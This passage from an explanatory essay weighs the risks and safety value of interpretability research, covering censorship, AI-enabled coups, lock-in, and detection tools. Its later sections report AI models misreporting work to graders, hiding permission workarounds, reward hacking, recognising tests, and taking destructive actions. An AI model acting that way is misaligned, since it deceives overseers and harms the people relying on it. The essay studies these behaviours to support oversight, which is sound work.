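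Secrecy has drawbacks, as Soares acknowledged. It slows research and makes it harder for newcomers to join. Outsiders would also find it harder to check a company's claims about its own models. Many interpretability researchers work for companies that build the most powerful AI, and a promise not to publish would not stop them from sharing insights with their colleagues. The network would also need rules about what members may share inside their companies.

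Charbel-Raphaël has since withdrawn most of this part of his critique. In his review he thought it likely that sparse autoencoders could become useful for safety without increasing capabilities much, and that researchers could use interpretability more easily to remove abilities than to add them. But he would not be very surprised if the field led to a new approach to AI that learned from much less data.

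Soares's key premise also looks weaker now that researchers have found safety uses for partial tools. Developers can use them to investigate an incident or improve a test without understanding the whole model, so some safety benefits can come before the discoveries he feared. But his argument was about the understanding needed to prevent a catastrophe, and no current tool is reliable enough for that. It remains unknown whether the capability discoveries would come before that understanding.

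### Capability without control

Kross, in a 2023 essay that Charbel-Raphaël also cites, proposed a criterion for individual projects. A project is harmful if it makes AI more capable without making it easier to align with human goals. Research that makes powerful models cheaper to train therefore counts as dangerous, while research that helps people steer a model is less so. The argument behind this criterion is:

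- Premise: Making AI more capable without giving people more control over it increases the danger.
- Key premise: Understanding a model does not by itself give people control over it.
- Premise: Developers can still use that understanding to get more out of their models.
- Conclusion: Interpretability research tends to be harmful unless researchers tie it closely to ways of controlling models.

Kross compares this to sitting in a self-driving car that is about to hit a wall. A better estimate of the angle of impact would not help the passenger stop or turn.

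A developer has more options than that passenger, because a developer that finds a dangerous goal in a model can decline to release the model even if nobody knows how to remove the goal. Kross's criterion therefore seems too harsh on research that only reads models. Such research can also help with control, because reading and steering share many methods.

Kross also doubted that secrecy would solve the problem. A laboratory that studies only interpretability cannot make anyone else's models safer unless it shares its results. If it shares them with a few leading companies, those companies may use them to build stronger models, and if it publishes them, anyone can. Soares's network tries to avoid this by sharing only with people who have promised not to advance capabilities, but some of those people would eventually have to apply the findings to the most powerful models. Kross conceded that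 developers seemed to ignore much interpretability research or get little use from it, so its harm in 2023 was probably small.

The criterion also doesn't cover who gains control. Kross considered it relatively safe to find a model's representation of its goal and rewrite it to match what humans want, but a government could use the same method to make a model serve only the country's ruler.

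## The case that it gives developers and states more control over AI values

Much work on AI safety aims to make models reliably do what people want. Critics object that whoever has the tools for this can use them for their own ends. A method that stops a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre that a government wants people to forget. Critics worry that interpretability could give the few companies and states that control the leading models more power over what those models value.

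### Alignment methods as a censor's tools

Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that alignment methods are dual-use, meaning people can use them for harm as well as good. They start from a common definition of alignment as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. The definition does not specify which humans, and the methods work for any of them. Ball and Hackemann worry most about censorship, in which a model withholds information, and manipulation, in which it distorts facts or slants its answers, often without the user knowing.

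Every kind of alignment suppresses or alters some of a model's answers, so Ball and Hackemann need a way to tell misuse from ordinary safety work. They accept that societies disagree about cases such as hate speech. But they think that a use of alignment clearly counts as misuse if it does either of the following:

- It violates internationally recognized human rights, including freedom of expression, freedom of thought and access to information.
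- It serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of billions of users, who can neither see the decisions nor challenge them.

The condition about private interests is hard to apply. A company that quietly trains its chatbot to recommend the company's products might meet it, though few people would consider this as serious as hiding a massacre.

Ball and Hackemann focus on states and on the companies that train the most widely used models. States usually don't build these models, but they can pass laws that make companies promote approved views, or ban the alternatives. A government could also stretch a legal category such as "harmful content" to cover dissent, perhaps in the name of national security. Companies have more direct control, because they choose the training data, the training goals and the rules a model follows. Ball and Hackemann give less attention to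 people who adapt someone else's model, because those people have less money and reach fewer users.

Ease and depth of control tend to pull in opposite directions, as Ball and Hackemann's comparison of the main methods shows:

| | Filtering the initial training data | Later training on preferences or rules | Controls while the model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The initial training process | The model's weights | The running system |
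| Computing power | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of making changes | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of the change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

A model cannot report an event that its training data never mentioned, unless someone supplies the information later. Filtering the data therefore has the deepest effect, but changing the filter requires training the model again from the start. In later training, a company can choose reviewers who share its ideology and reward the answers they prefer. It can also train the model on written principles, which are easier to revise. Users can sometimes get around this training with prompts called jailbreaks. At run time, a company can block particular questions or answers with filters, and it can give the model a system prompt,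 a set of standing instructions that users usually don't see. The company can change a system prompt in minutes, but this doesn't change the model's underlying knowledge.

These methods matter more as more people rely on chatbots for information. Ball and Hackemann cite a survey of six countries in which the share of people using generative AI weekly rose from 18% to 34% between 2024 and 2025. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, supply the leading models. A company that wants to sell its model in a country with strict censorship may find it cheaper to follow that country's rules everywhere than to train a separate version.

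### Censorship in China and the changes to Grok

Chinese companies use all three kinds of method. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require AI-generated content to align with "socialist core values" and prohibit content that threatens national unity or social stability. According to news reports that Ball and Hackemann cite, companies filter politically sensitive material out of their training data and compile lists of forbidden keywords. The regulator reportedly expects each company to test its model on 20,000 to 70,000 questions. Companies must also prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model has to refuse, about half of them on political ideology or criticism of the Communist Party.

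Journalists at the *Financial Times* saw the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping. The answer then disappeared and a refusal replaced it, presumably because a separate run-time filter had caught it.

Censorship can also spread to models whose makers never intended it. Some Western models avoid sensitive subjects when people write to them in simplified Chinese. Ball and Hackemann attribute this to the Chinese government's influence over the simplified Chinese text available for training.

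Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, shows that a private owner can change a model's politics very quickly, though without reliably predicting what else will change. Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with, on subjects such as left-wing violence and non-binary genders, and the model's tone soon changed. Grok also promoted claims about an alleged white genocide in South Africa, apparently because of changes to its system prompt. After its prompt included an instruction to be more "politically incorrect", Grok also praised Hitler and produced antisemitic replies.

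### The extra premise about interpretability

Neither the Chinese companies nor Musk needed interpretability for any of this. Ball and Hackemann base their argument on data filtering, later training and run-time controls. A critic who extends it to interpretability must also argue that understanding a model's internals would let a controller shape its values more cheaply, precisely or reliably than these methods do.

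Interpretability research may give developers and states more control over AI values. Existing censorship often hides information without removing it, and a censor might want a way to find and suppress that knowledge inside the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) examined the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 on the 99 topics that appeared most often in a collection of censored articles. On nearly all of them, the model used many more words related to the topic in its written reasoning than in its final answer. Cyberey and Evans (2025) found in *Steering the CensorShip* that they could steer open models to censor more as well as less.

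However, a censor may gain little from such methods if a prompt works just as well. When Nguyen and colleagues tried to restore a model's hidden knowledge, a short addition to the prompt worked far better than steering. Interpretability would help a censor mainly where prompts and filters let too much through or have side effects like Grok's, and current ways of editing a model's internals can also have side effects.

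The extra premise is more plausible when a controller wants obedience. A censor can find out whether a chatbot will discuss a forbidden subject by asking it. A ruler who wants AI to run the police or the army has a harder problem, because the model may never have received the most important order, such as one to arrest the legislature. A model that would refuse the real order might still obey it in a test, so the ruler cannot be sure the model is loyal just by observing its behaviour.

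### Power without reluctant subordinates

*The Alignment Trap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that controllable AI could remove limits that have restrained even the worst dictators. Stalin could never be certain that his subordinates were loyal. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, relied on informants who made mistakes and sometimes changed sides. Hitler blundered when he tried to direct military operations in detail, because nobody can manage so much alone. Soviet planners could not process information fast enough to run an economy. In the essay's main scenario, a government uses obedient AI to watch its citizens, predict dissent and improve its propaganda. This makes the existing rulers much harder to resist, even though the AI never takes over.

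Loyalty is also central to *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025). Someone who wants to seize a country today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and can fail if enough of them refuse. Advanced AI could do their work instead. The paper's main concerns are AI systems openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and small groups with exclusive access to the most powerful AI. A head of state might demand military systems that obey them personally rather than the law. A company executive could plant a hidden loyalty in a model that the armed forces later adopt.

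Replacing people with copies of one model also changes the kind of risk a coup leader faces. If 1,000 soldiers each had an independent 1% chance of refusing an unlawful order, about ten would probably refuse, and others might follow their example. If 1,000 copies of a model replaced them, and the model had a 1% chance of being disloyal, then 99% of the time no copy would refuse, but the other 1% of the time they all might. The coup leader would no longer need to win over the soldiers, but would have a very strong reason to inspect the model for disloyalty.

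Death also limits how long a ruler can enforce policies. After Stalin died in 1953, his successors released many prisoners and later denounced him. AI systems do not age, and a ruler could train them to keep enforcing the same policies after the ruler dies.

### How control could become permanent

Lock-in is a situation in which one set of values or rulers becomes very hard to displace. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), an essay published by Forethought, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make extreme lock-in technically possible. An institution could digitally store a detailed record of its values, or entire AI systems that hold them. It could keep copies in many places and use error correction to detect and repair damaged data. If later systems disagreed about what the original values required, the institution could run an earlier system and consult it. If it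 also had enough power to defeat its rivals, it could probably pursue the same values for millions of years or longer. The argument does not establish how likely anyone is to do this.

Together with the argument about coups, it suggests a way for interpretability to contribute to lock-in:

1. The controller reads a model's values. Ordinary tests can reveal many of them, so this step needs interpretability only if the model may be hiding something.
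2. The controller edits those values, so that the model favours the controller and stops refusing unlawful orders. Later training and system prompts can already do some of this. Interpretability is useful here but not essential.
3. The controller verifies that the model will obey. This step needs interpretability, or some other evidence that the model cannot fake by behaving well in tests.
4. The controller replaces the soldiers, police and officials who might refuse. This requires very capable AI and, for physical work, robots. It does not require interpretability, though a cautious controller would want to complete the previous step first.
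5. The controller checks each successor system for drift, meaning a gradual change in its values. An exact copy needs no interpretability, since a computer can compare its weights with the original number by number. But a controller who never upgrades may fall behind rivals, and a new model could have different values that ordinary tests do not reveal.

Interpretability therefore matters most for verifying obedience, at the start and whenever the controller adopts a new model. A reckless ruler could skip verification, but that would endanger the ruler too. In the discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one commenter argued that anyone attempting such a coup would probably make it very easy for a misaligned AI to seize power. The coup leader would have to trust the AI with that power and could not easily use other people to keep it in check.

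A ruler who understands that an AI might betray its master has a selfish reason not to use it in a coup, and better interpretability could remove that reason. Suppose a ruler believes there is a 20% chance of betrayal and will attempt a coup only if the chance is below 5%. If a reliable inspection lowers it to 2%, the ruler goes ahead. The AI is now safer to use, but the country faces a dictatorship and a small risk of AI takeover, neither of which it would otherwise have faced from this ruler. If the ruler would have acted anyway, the same inspection cuts the risk of betrayal from 20% to 2%, which would improve the odds of survival but also help keep the dictator in power.

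Even an inaccurate inspection can encourage a cautious ruler. A commenter on *The Alignment Trap* warned that people who want to use AI to grab power may be more willing to build it if the available safety techniques merely seem good.

Much of this argument remains theoretical. *Here Are The Pathways*, a LessWrong post on routes to lock-in, lists "successful alignment to bad values" among the ways an AI-enabled coup could produce a totalitarian regime, but notes that there is little empirical work on this kind of threat. In the cases from China and Grok, controllers changed what chatbots tell the public. Building an AI army and confirming that it will obey is a much larger step.

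### Other means of control

Censors have methods that do not depend on alignment. Governments can ban a model, as Ball and Hackemann acknowledge, and Western chatbots are already unavailable in China. This is a strong reply to the claim that interpretability will greatly increase censorship. It is less relevant to obedience, because a ruler cannot learn from banning foreign models whether a domestic one would follow an order to fire on protesters.

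Interpretability could still help censors if it closed the gaps that existing methods leave. Ball and Hackemann describe a libertarian view in which jailbreaks are a kind of "freedom insurance". People in repressive countries use virtual private networks to get around internet censorship, and they could use jailbreaks to get around a model's censorship. Criminals can use jailbreaks too, so if researchers found a way to make models resist all jailbreaks, it would help prevent serious crimes in some countries but leave dissidents in others with fewer sources of information.

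### Legal limits on controllers

Law can stop some controllers from abusing these tools. The European Union's AI Act and Digital Services Act prohibit some manipulative practices and require companies to disclose information about their systems. In the United States, the Constitution's protection of speech would probably prevent the government from ordering companies to censor their models. But Ball and Hackemann point out that it may also partly protect a company that slants its own model.

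These laws also depend on independent courts and on officials who can check what companies have done. They are weakest against a ruler who controls the courts, and the lock-in argument is mainly about such rulers. Coups are already illegal almost everywhere, so the law has to work before one is attempted, for instance by limiting who can change military AI's instructions. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI systems not to help with coups and to have models audited for secret loyalties, which interpretability could help expose.

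### Whether uncontrolled AI would be worse

Several commenters on *The Alignment Trap* replied that the alternative to AI under human control may be AI that nobody controls. One observed that most of the essay's argument applies equally to a misaligned AI, which could coordinate with copies of itself and would keep the power it gathered. This commenter thought that people using AI to gain power would probably be less bad than AI gaining power for itself, though that would depend on the people and the AI. The commenter also doubted that developers would stop building more powerful systems just because they did not know how to make them obey.

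If that is right, power would still become concentrated if interpretability were held back, but an AI would be more likely to end up with it. The reply is weaker if developers can control AI by other means, such as monitoring and security. Interpretability would then add less to humanity's chance of survival, but it could still give an ambitious ruler the confidence to act. Another commenter feared that a hateful ruler with obedient AI could cause enormous suffering, which some people would consider worse than extinction.

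Human control might also be temporary. One participant in the discussion estimated a 70 to 85% chance that an AI would eventually hold this power, but expected people to hold it for some years first. A ruler who gained power with a model's help could later lose it to a more capable model.

The essay suggests slowing AI development, strengthening checks and balances, and perhaps keeping some safety research private. But if the leading companies stopped publishing, they would keep the tools while outsiders lost them. Ball and Hackemann would continue alignment research, since unaligned AI can also cause serious harm. They favour disclosure to independent auditors, competition between many models, and standard tests for censorship and political bias that outsiders can run without a company's help.

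The effect on power may also depend on the kind of safety research. One commenter argued that research demonstrating AI's dangers should make power grabs less attractive, because it gives would-be dictators more reason to fear their own systems. Interpretability could have this effect when it reveals that an apparently obedient model is scheming. It could make power grabs more attractive when it gives a ruler confidence that the model isn't scheming.

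## How well the tools detect deception and cheating in real models

Some researchers test interpretability tools by planting a fault in a model and checking whether a tool can find it. Others look for deception or cheating that arose in ordinary training. Researchers who plant faults can count how often a tool finds them, but planted faults may be much easier or harder to find than natural ones. Developers most need to catch natural faults, but nobody has a complete list of them, so researchers can't work out what share a tool misses.

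### The auditing game

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built a model with a hidden objective and asked teams of researchers to find it. This seems to be the trial that Amodei described, in which several teams found a planted flaw. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain how the model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, acquired its objective. It was first trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as favoring chocolate in recipes, and others were dangerous, such as penalizing advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

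An auditor who notices the chocolate has found only one of the odd behaviours. To win, the auditor must discover the motive behind all of them, which is to exploit known errors in reward models.

The game is weaker evidence for interpretability than it first seemed. In a later online exchange, Marks said that semantic search, which finds passages by their meaning, was a good alternative. He concluded that it was easier to understand training data without interpretability than researchers had realized. Later experiments with AI agents as auditors support the same conclusion. The agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on data that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained on data without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that such autoencoders may mainly be a complicated way to search for incriminating text.

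Developers have their own training data, so even a complicated tool for searching it could be useful to them. But the data that caused a real fault might be extremely rare, or the fault might not come from any particular documents.

### Finding the motive without the data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tried the game with natural language autoencoders. At first the copy of the model that writes the descriptions produces nonsense, because it has never received an activation as input. The researchers begin by training it, and the copy that rebuilds activations, on summaries of ordinary text written by Claude Opus 4.5. They measure how accurately the tool rebuilds activations as:

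score = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

A tool that always guessed the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect tool would score 1. If guessing the mean gives an average squared error of 10 and the tool's is 3, the tool scores 0.7. The tools typically scored 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

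The two copies could get a high score by developing a private code that only looks like English. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

In the auditing game, the auditor was an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did not know about the original game. It could question the target model and read its internals with tools that the researchers had trained only on generic text. In a typical win, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, then found descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias. Anthropic reports that the agent found the hidden motive in 12 to 15% of its attempts with the new tool and in less than 3% without it, even when it had other interpretability tools.

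This is a large improvement, but the agent still failed at least 85% of the time. A developer could run it repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent 12% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 72% of the time. But real attempts would share many blind spots, and a developer who did not already know the answer would have to decide which of the ten reports to believe.

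The researchers also had an advantage most auditors would lack, because earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias just before the middle of the model, and they read activations from there. When they used a layer two-thirds of the way through, the descriptions often mentioned particular biases but never the idea that connected them. The researchers had also revised the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, which they thought the old rules undervalued.

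Searching the training data remained a strong alternative to the new tool. Agents that could search only the early training data found the invented documents almost immediately, and the tool gave them no further benefit. Agents that could also search data from later stages of training mostly looked there, which was the wrong place, and the tool helped them.

### Deception that nobody planted

Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. For Opus 4.6, they helped explain the replies in Russian and the misreported calculator result. The researchers checked their account of the calculator case with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributes to an answer. According to these graphs, the answer the model had worked out earlier influenced its reply more than the calculator's result did.

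The most incriminating case came from the training of Mythos Preview. The model was told to complete a task without using macros, which are shortcuts for longer pieces of code. It used one anyway and added a line to its script that set "No_macro_used=True". Its written output contained no reasoning about this, but the tool described the line as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task. A careful reader could have caught the broken rule by comparing the script with the instructions, but the tool added evidence that the false line was deliberate, which would have been hard to establish from the script alone.

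The researchers also tested whether such descriptions correspond to anything that affects behaviour. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but gave it a system prompt with a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the tool's description of the model's activation to mention a penalty instead of a reward. They converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation, which made the model much more likely to give an odd number. But small changes to the prompt altered the model's answers, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour in the publicly available version of the model.

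To measure how often Opus 4.6 recognized a test, the researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the model as aware if the description of any of these tokens referred to a test. The model counted as aware in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten it never mentioned a test in writing. The rate was 16% on an evaluation that checked whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files. The tool also flagged two of 50 real coding sessions, but both were conversations about designing tests.

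On the blackmail test, however, the tool found less awareness than the model's writing showed, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a reply thousands of tokens long. But even when the researchers looked at tokens right next to a written suspicion, the descriptions did not mention it.

The compute required also limits where developers can use the tool. Describing each activation takes about 500 tokens, so reading every token becomes impractical once a transcript exceeds about 10,000 tokens. Developers can use the tool to investigate a suspicious passage, but they need a method that uses less compute to find such passages.

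### What Anthropic's system cards report

Sparse autoencoders need little enough compute to run on more text. Anthropic used sparse autoencoder features for concepts such as reward hacking and deception to monitor samples of Mythos Preview's training transcripts, according to *Section 4b*, from a set of notes on the model's system card. The card itself describes cases in which the model hid that it had found a way around its permissions or that it had access to the correct answer.

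Anthropic also used the model's internals to look for awareness of being tested, and found it in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the same notes, gives the results for individual turns of conversation:

| Sign that the model was aware of a test | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| No sign | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal sign | 9.4% |
| Clear internal sign, nothing in writing | 6.5% |
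| Written sign, nothing clear internally | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

Clear internal signs of test awareness appeared in 6.8% of turns and written signs in 1.1%, so developers who read only the text would have missed most of the awareness that Anthropic detected. But the internal method missed almost three-quarters of the turns in which the model openly wrote about a test. The natural language autoencoder had the same weakness on the blackmail test.

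Later models gave similar results. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its internals indicated that, while taking these actions, it was aware they were transgressive. If that is right, the model had not simply misunderstood what it was allowed to do, and clearer instructions might not be enough to stop it.

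Digital Applied (2026) describes related findings from the system card for Claude Fable 5. In coding tasks that gave the model a strong opportunity to cheat the grader, about 24% of training episodes contained hidden awareness of being graded, and in 6% the model exploited the grading. The model almost never mentioned this in writing. The awareness affected how it presented its work, for example by making it hedge more, but did not affect the code.

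Anthropic found these problems in models it had trained normally, so they are more relevant to real deployments than a planted objective is. However, the percentages cover only the cases its tools flagged, and nobody knows how many cases the tools missed or flagged wrongly.

### Probes for reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing what the trainer wanted, such as by stealing an answer key or exploiting a bug in the grader. It can have serious consequences outside training, as when OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 to find out how to cheat on an evaluation.

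Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) measured reward hacking in three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max. It occurred in between 50% and 96% of runs on three common benchmarks for AI agents. The definition was broad and included reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution after being told to solve the problem independently. Most people would consider these much less serious than hacking a company.

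To build a detector, the researchers compared activations on simple, artificial code examples and took the average difference as a direction. They then searched internet text for the passages that most strongly activated it. One described computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests but not in ordinary use. Another described an AI meant to turn aerial photographs into maps and back again, which cheated by hiding information in the maps. Because the artificial examples were all code, these matches suggest that the direction represents a more general idea of gaming a measure.

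Goodfire reports that probes based on this work caught reward hacking that another language model missed when it read the written reasoning, and that the probes worked well beyond their training data. This result is more informative about real models than the auditing game, because nobody had planted the cheating that the probes found. A probe also takes much less compute than a second language model, so developers could run it throughout training. If it detected cheating, they could pause the run or repair the task that encouraged it. But Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

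The value of such a probe depends heavily on how often it raises false alarms. Anthropic recently searched 481 million transcripts for cybersecurity incidents. If nearly all of them were harmless and a probe wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, investigators would have about 4.8 million false alarms to review. Benchmarks full of cheating can hide a high false alarm rate. When 96% of runs contain reward hacking, a detector that flags every run is right 96% of the time but cannot distinguish cheating from honest work.

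Probes may also detect cheating sooner than other methods. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) studied models fine-tuned to hack rewards. Monitoring the models' activations as they wrote revealed signs of hacking earlier than evaluating their finished answers did. An early warning matters most for agents, because a developer could stop an agent before it ran a harmful command. But cheating that develops naturally may leave weaker signs than cheating that researchers deliberately train into a model.

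### When reading the output works just as well

The LessWrong post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* shows that a probe can be extremely accurate without being useful. Its author trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, to do arithmetic, and planted a bug in the grader so that it also accepted the sum of all the numbers, even when the problem required subtraction. The model never found the bug on its own. The author then printed the wrong answer in the prompt as a hint, gave an example of copying it and made the arithmetic harder. Within about five training steps, the model stopped calculating and copied the hint every time.

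A probe detected the cheating with a score of 0.998. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen cheating answer above a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. But a simple program that checked whether the answer matched the hint was right every time, and a detector that used only the size of the answer scored 0.98, because the wrong answers tended to be larger. Before the model began to write, when a warning would have been most useful, the probe scored only 0.565.

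The author then tried to produce a better-disguised hack by requiring the model to show its work. The grader did not check whether the steps were correct, so the model could have made up steps and then copied the hint. It rarely did this, and instead learned to do the arithmetic more accurately. The author tested only one small model on one artificial task and ran each experiment once. A more capable model might learn to disguise its cheating.

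The experiment is consistent with Goodfire's findings because the two studies looked at different kinds of cheating. Anyone reading the prompt could see the hint that the model copied, but a memorized solution can look exactly like one the model worked out. Probes are most useful when the output looks honest and is hard to check.

Asking a model a question can also be an easy alternative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that developers might detect test awareness by showing the model a transcript and asking whether it came from an evaluation. They warn that the model could notice clues it had not put together when it first answered, and that a deceptive model could lie.

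### What sparse autoencoders failed to detect

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published results that helped turn their team away from sparse autoencoders. They tried to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters. They had hoped that a detector based on a few autoencoder features would be less likely than an ordinary probe to rely on accidental clues in the training data.

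They trained the detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with new jailbreaks disguising some of the harmful requests. Other requests only looked harmful, such as one that asked for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question. The results were:

- The ordinary probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests.
- A detector that used a single autoencoder feature did poorly even on the examples it had trained on.
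- A detector that used about 20 features did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones.
- Further training of the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half the gap with the ordinary probe.

The researchers also trained a probe on activations that an autoencoder had rebuilt. It did worse on unfamiliar requests than a probe trained on the original activations, which suggests that autoencoders discard information needed to recognize harmful intent. Autoencoders did help the team find flaws in its data, such as formatting differences between the harmful and harmless training examples that a detector could have used as a shortcut. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could identify such problems about as well.

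Autoencoders may also miss most of the features they are meant to find. Researchers usually cannot test this because nobody knows a real model's true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used artificial data with known features, of which the autoencoders recovered only 9%. Real activations may be easier or harder to separate, but a developer should not assume that an autoencoder will contain a feature for every dangerous concept.

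Marks thinks the DeepMind experiment reveals less about autoencoders than the DeepMind team suggests. Even if an autoencoder separated every concept perfectly, he would not necessarily expect a detector based on a few of those concepts to work better than an ordinary probe. He thinks the result should instead lower expectations of interpretability in general. The team replied that a useful tool should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent, and that the large performance gap is still evidence against autoencoders.

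Part of this dispute is about what counts as interpretability. Marks excludes probes that researchers use only to classify activations, without trying to understand the direction they have found. On his definition, a simpler method outperformed interpretability in this experiment. A broader definition includes any method that explains or predicts behaviour from a model's internals. The experiment was a success for interpretability in that sense, because it produced a highly accurate detector that needs little compute.

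The choice of tool also depends on what the developer already knows. To train a probe, researchers need examples of the behaviour they want to detect, and they may have none for a kind of deception nobody has thought of. Smith and colleagues therefore still recommend sparse autoencoders for exploring puzzling behaviour. Marks thinks most of interpretability's value lies in overseeing a model's reasoning when researchers lack data that isolates the problem.

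### Whether networks are easier to read than researchers thought

Developers might not need sparse autoencoders if Nick Cammarata of Goodfire is right that most neurons have one main function. His work interested Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, during talks about acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

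In earlier work, features that seemed precise turned out to be much vaguer, according to *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. A feature labelled "God", for example, might activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. Teams that mapped the same model also got different results. These problems arose with features that combine many neurons, so they do not refute Cammarata's claim about individual neurons. But neuron labels could fail in the same way, especially if they describe only the texts that activate a neuron most strongly. Smith and colleagues found that weak activations of autoencoder features often made little sense.

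Even accurate neuron labels might not reveal deception, because a deceptive plan could involve thousands of neurons whose individual functions look harmless. Researchers could test Cammarata's approach more directly by giving auditors neuron labels for a model with a planted objective. If the auditors found the objective more often than with search or natural language autoencoders, developers would have a good reason to use the labels in real audits.

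## When a clean result gives false assurance

Suppose a developer uses an interpretability tool to check a new model for signs of deception and finds none. Either the model is honest or the tool missed something. If the tool had flagged a suspicious pattern, researchers could have investigated it, for example by changing the pattern and watching how the model's behaviour changed. A clean result gives them no pattern to investigate, so its value depends on how often the tool misses deception. A developer who underestimates that rate will be more confident in the model's safety than the evidence supports.

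### What a clean result is worth

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is deceptive before anyone inspects it. In trials, the tool has caught 90% of deceptive models and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that the model is deceptive despite a clean result:

P(deceptive | clean) = (0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.99) = 0.020 / 0.812 ≈ 2.5%

But the deceptive models in the trials may have been easy to catch. If the tool catches only 40% of models that hide their deception well, and a deceptive model would be one of those, the figure is much higher:

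P(deceptive | clean) = (0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.99) = 0.120 / 0.912 ≈ 13%

For 1,000 such models, the results would be:

| | Tool catches 90% | Tool catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive models flagged | 180 | 80 |
| Honest models flagged | 8 | 8 |
| Deceptive models passed | 20 | 120 |
| Honest models passed | 792 | 792 |
| Chance that a flagged model is deceptive | 96% | 91% |
| Chance that a passed model is deceptive | 2.5% | 13% |

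With the lower catch rate, a warning is almost as reliable as before, because the tool still flags very few honest models. But the risk that a model is dishonest despite a clean result is about five times as high.

A clean result from even the weaker tool lowers the estimated chance of deception from 20% to 13%. The harm comes from overestimating the catch rate. Suppose the developer will release the model only if the chance of deception is below 5%. The developer holds the model back if it has no tool or if it estimates the tool's catch rate correctly. A developer who wrongly trusts the 90% figure releases the model, and would have been safer with no tool.

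### Why nobody knows the real catch rate

To measure how often a detector catches deception, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that the field lacks such examples for strategic deception, in which an AI systematically tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something.

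AI systems, like animals, may mislead others without intending to. A stick insect fools predators without doing anything. A dog may whine at the door when it only wants to play in the garden, because whining has worked before. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs to change what an opponent believes. Developers most need to catch AI systems that resemble the poker player, but many test cases may be closer to the dog. For instance, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may have no aim of misleading her.

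In other tests the model plays a role, such as a secret service agent with a reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given this role, told the president that everything was secure, but it also described its rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. When the researchers asked it who would write prompts like these, it very often guessed that an AI researcher would. A tool that flags this answer to the president as deceptive may have detected role-play instead.

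If researchers instead label a model deceptive only when it writes in its reasoning that it intends to deceive, they will count as honest any model that deceives without writing this down. A tool could score very well on such examples by detecting explicit talk of deception, then fail on the models that hide their intentions best.

This is a good reason to suspect that real catch rates are lower than those in trials, but it does not show how much lower. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda accept that detectors developed on simple cases might also work on harder ones, as has often happened in machine learning. The fall from 90% to 40% in the example above is only an illustration.

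According to *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, researchers do not know how to get from a description of a network's circuits to claims about what the network believes or intends. Until they do, they could use more powerful interpretability tools to learn far more about a model's mechanisms and still be unable to build a reliable deception detector.

### Nanda's argument against high reliability

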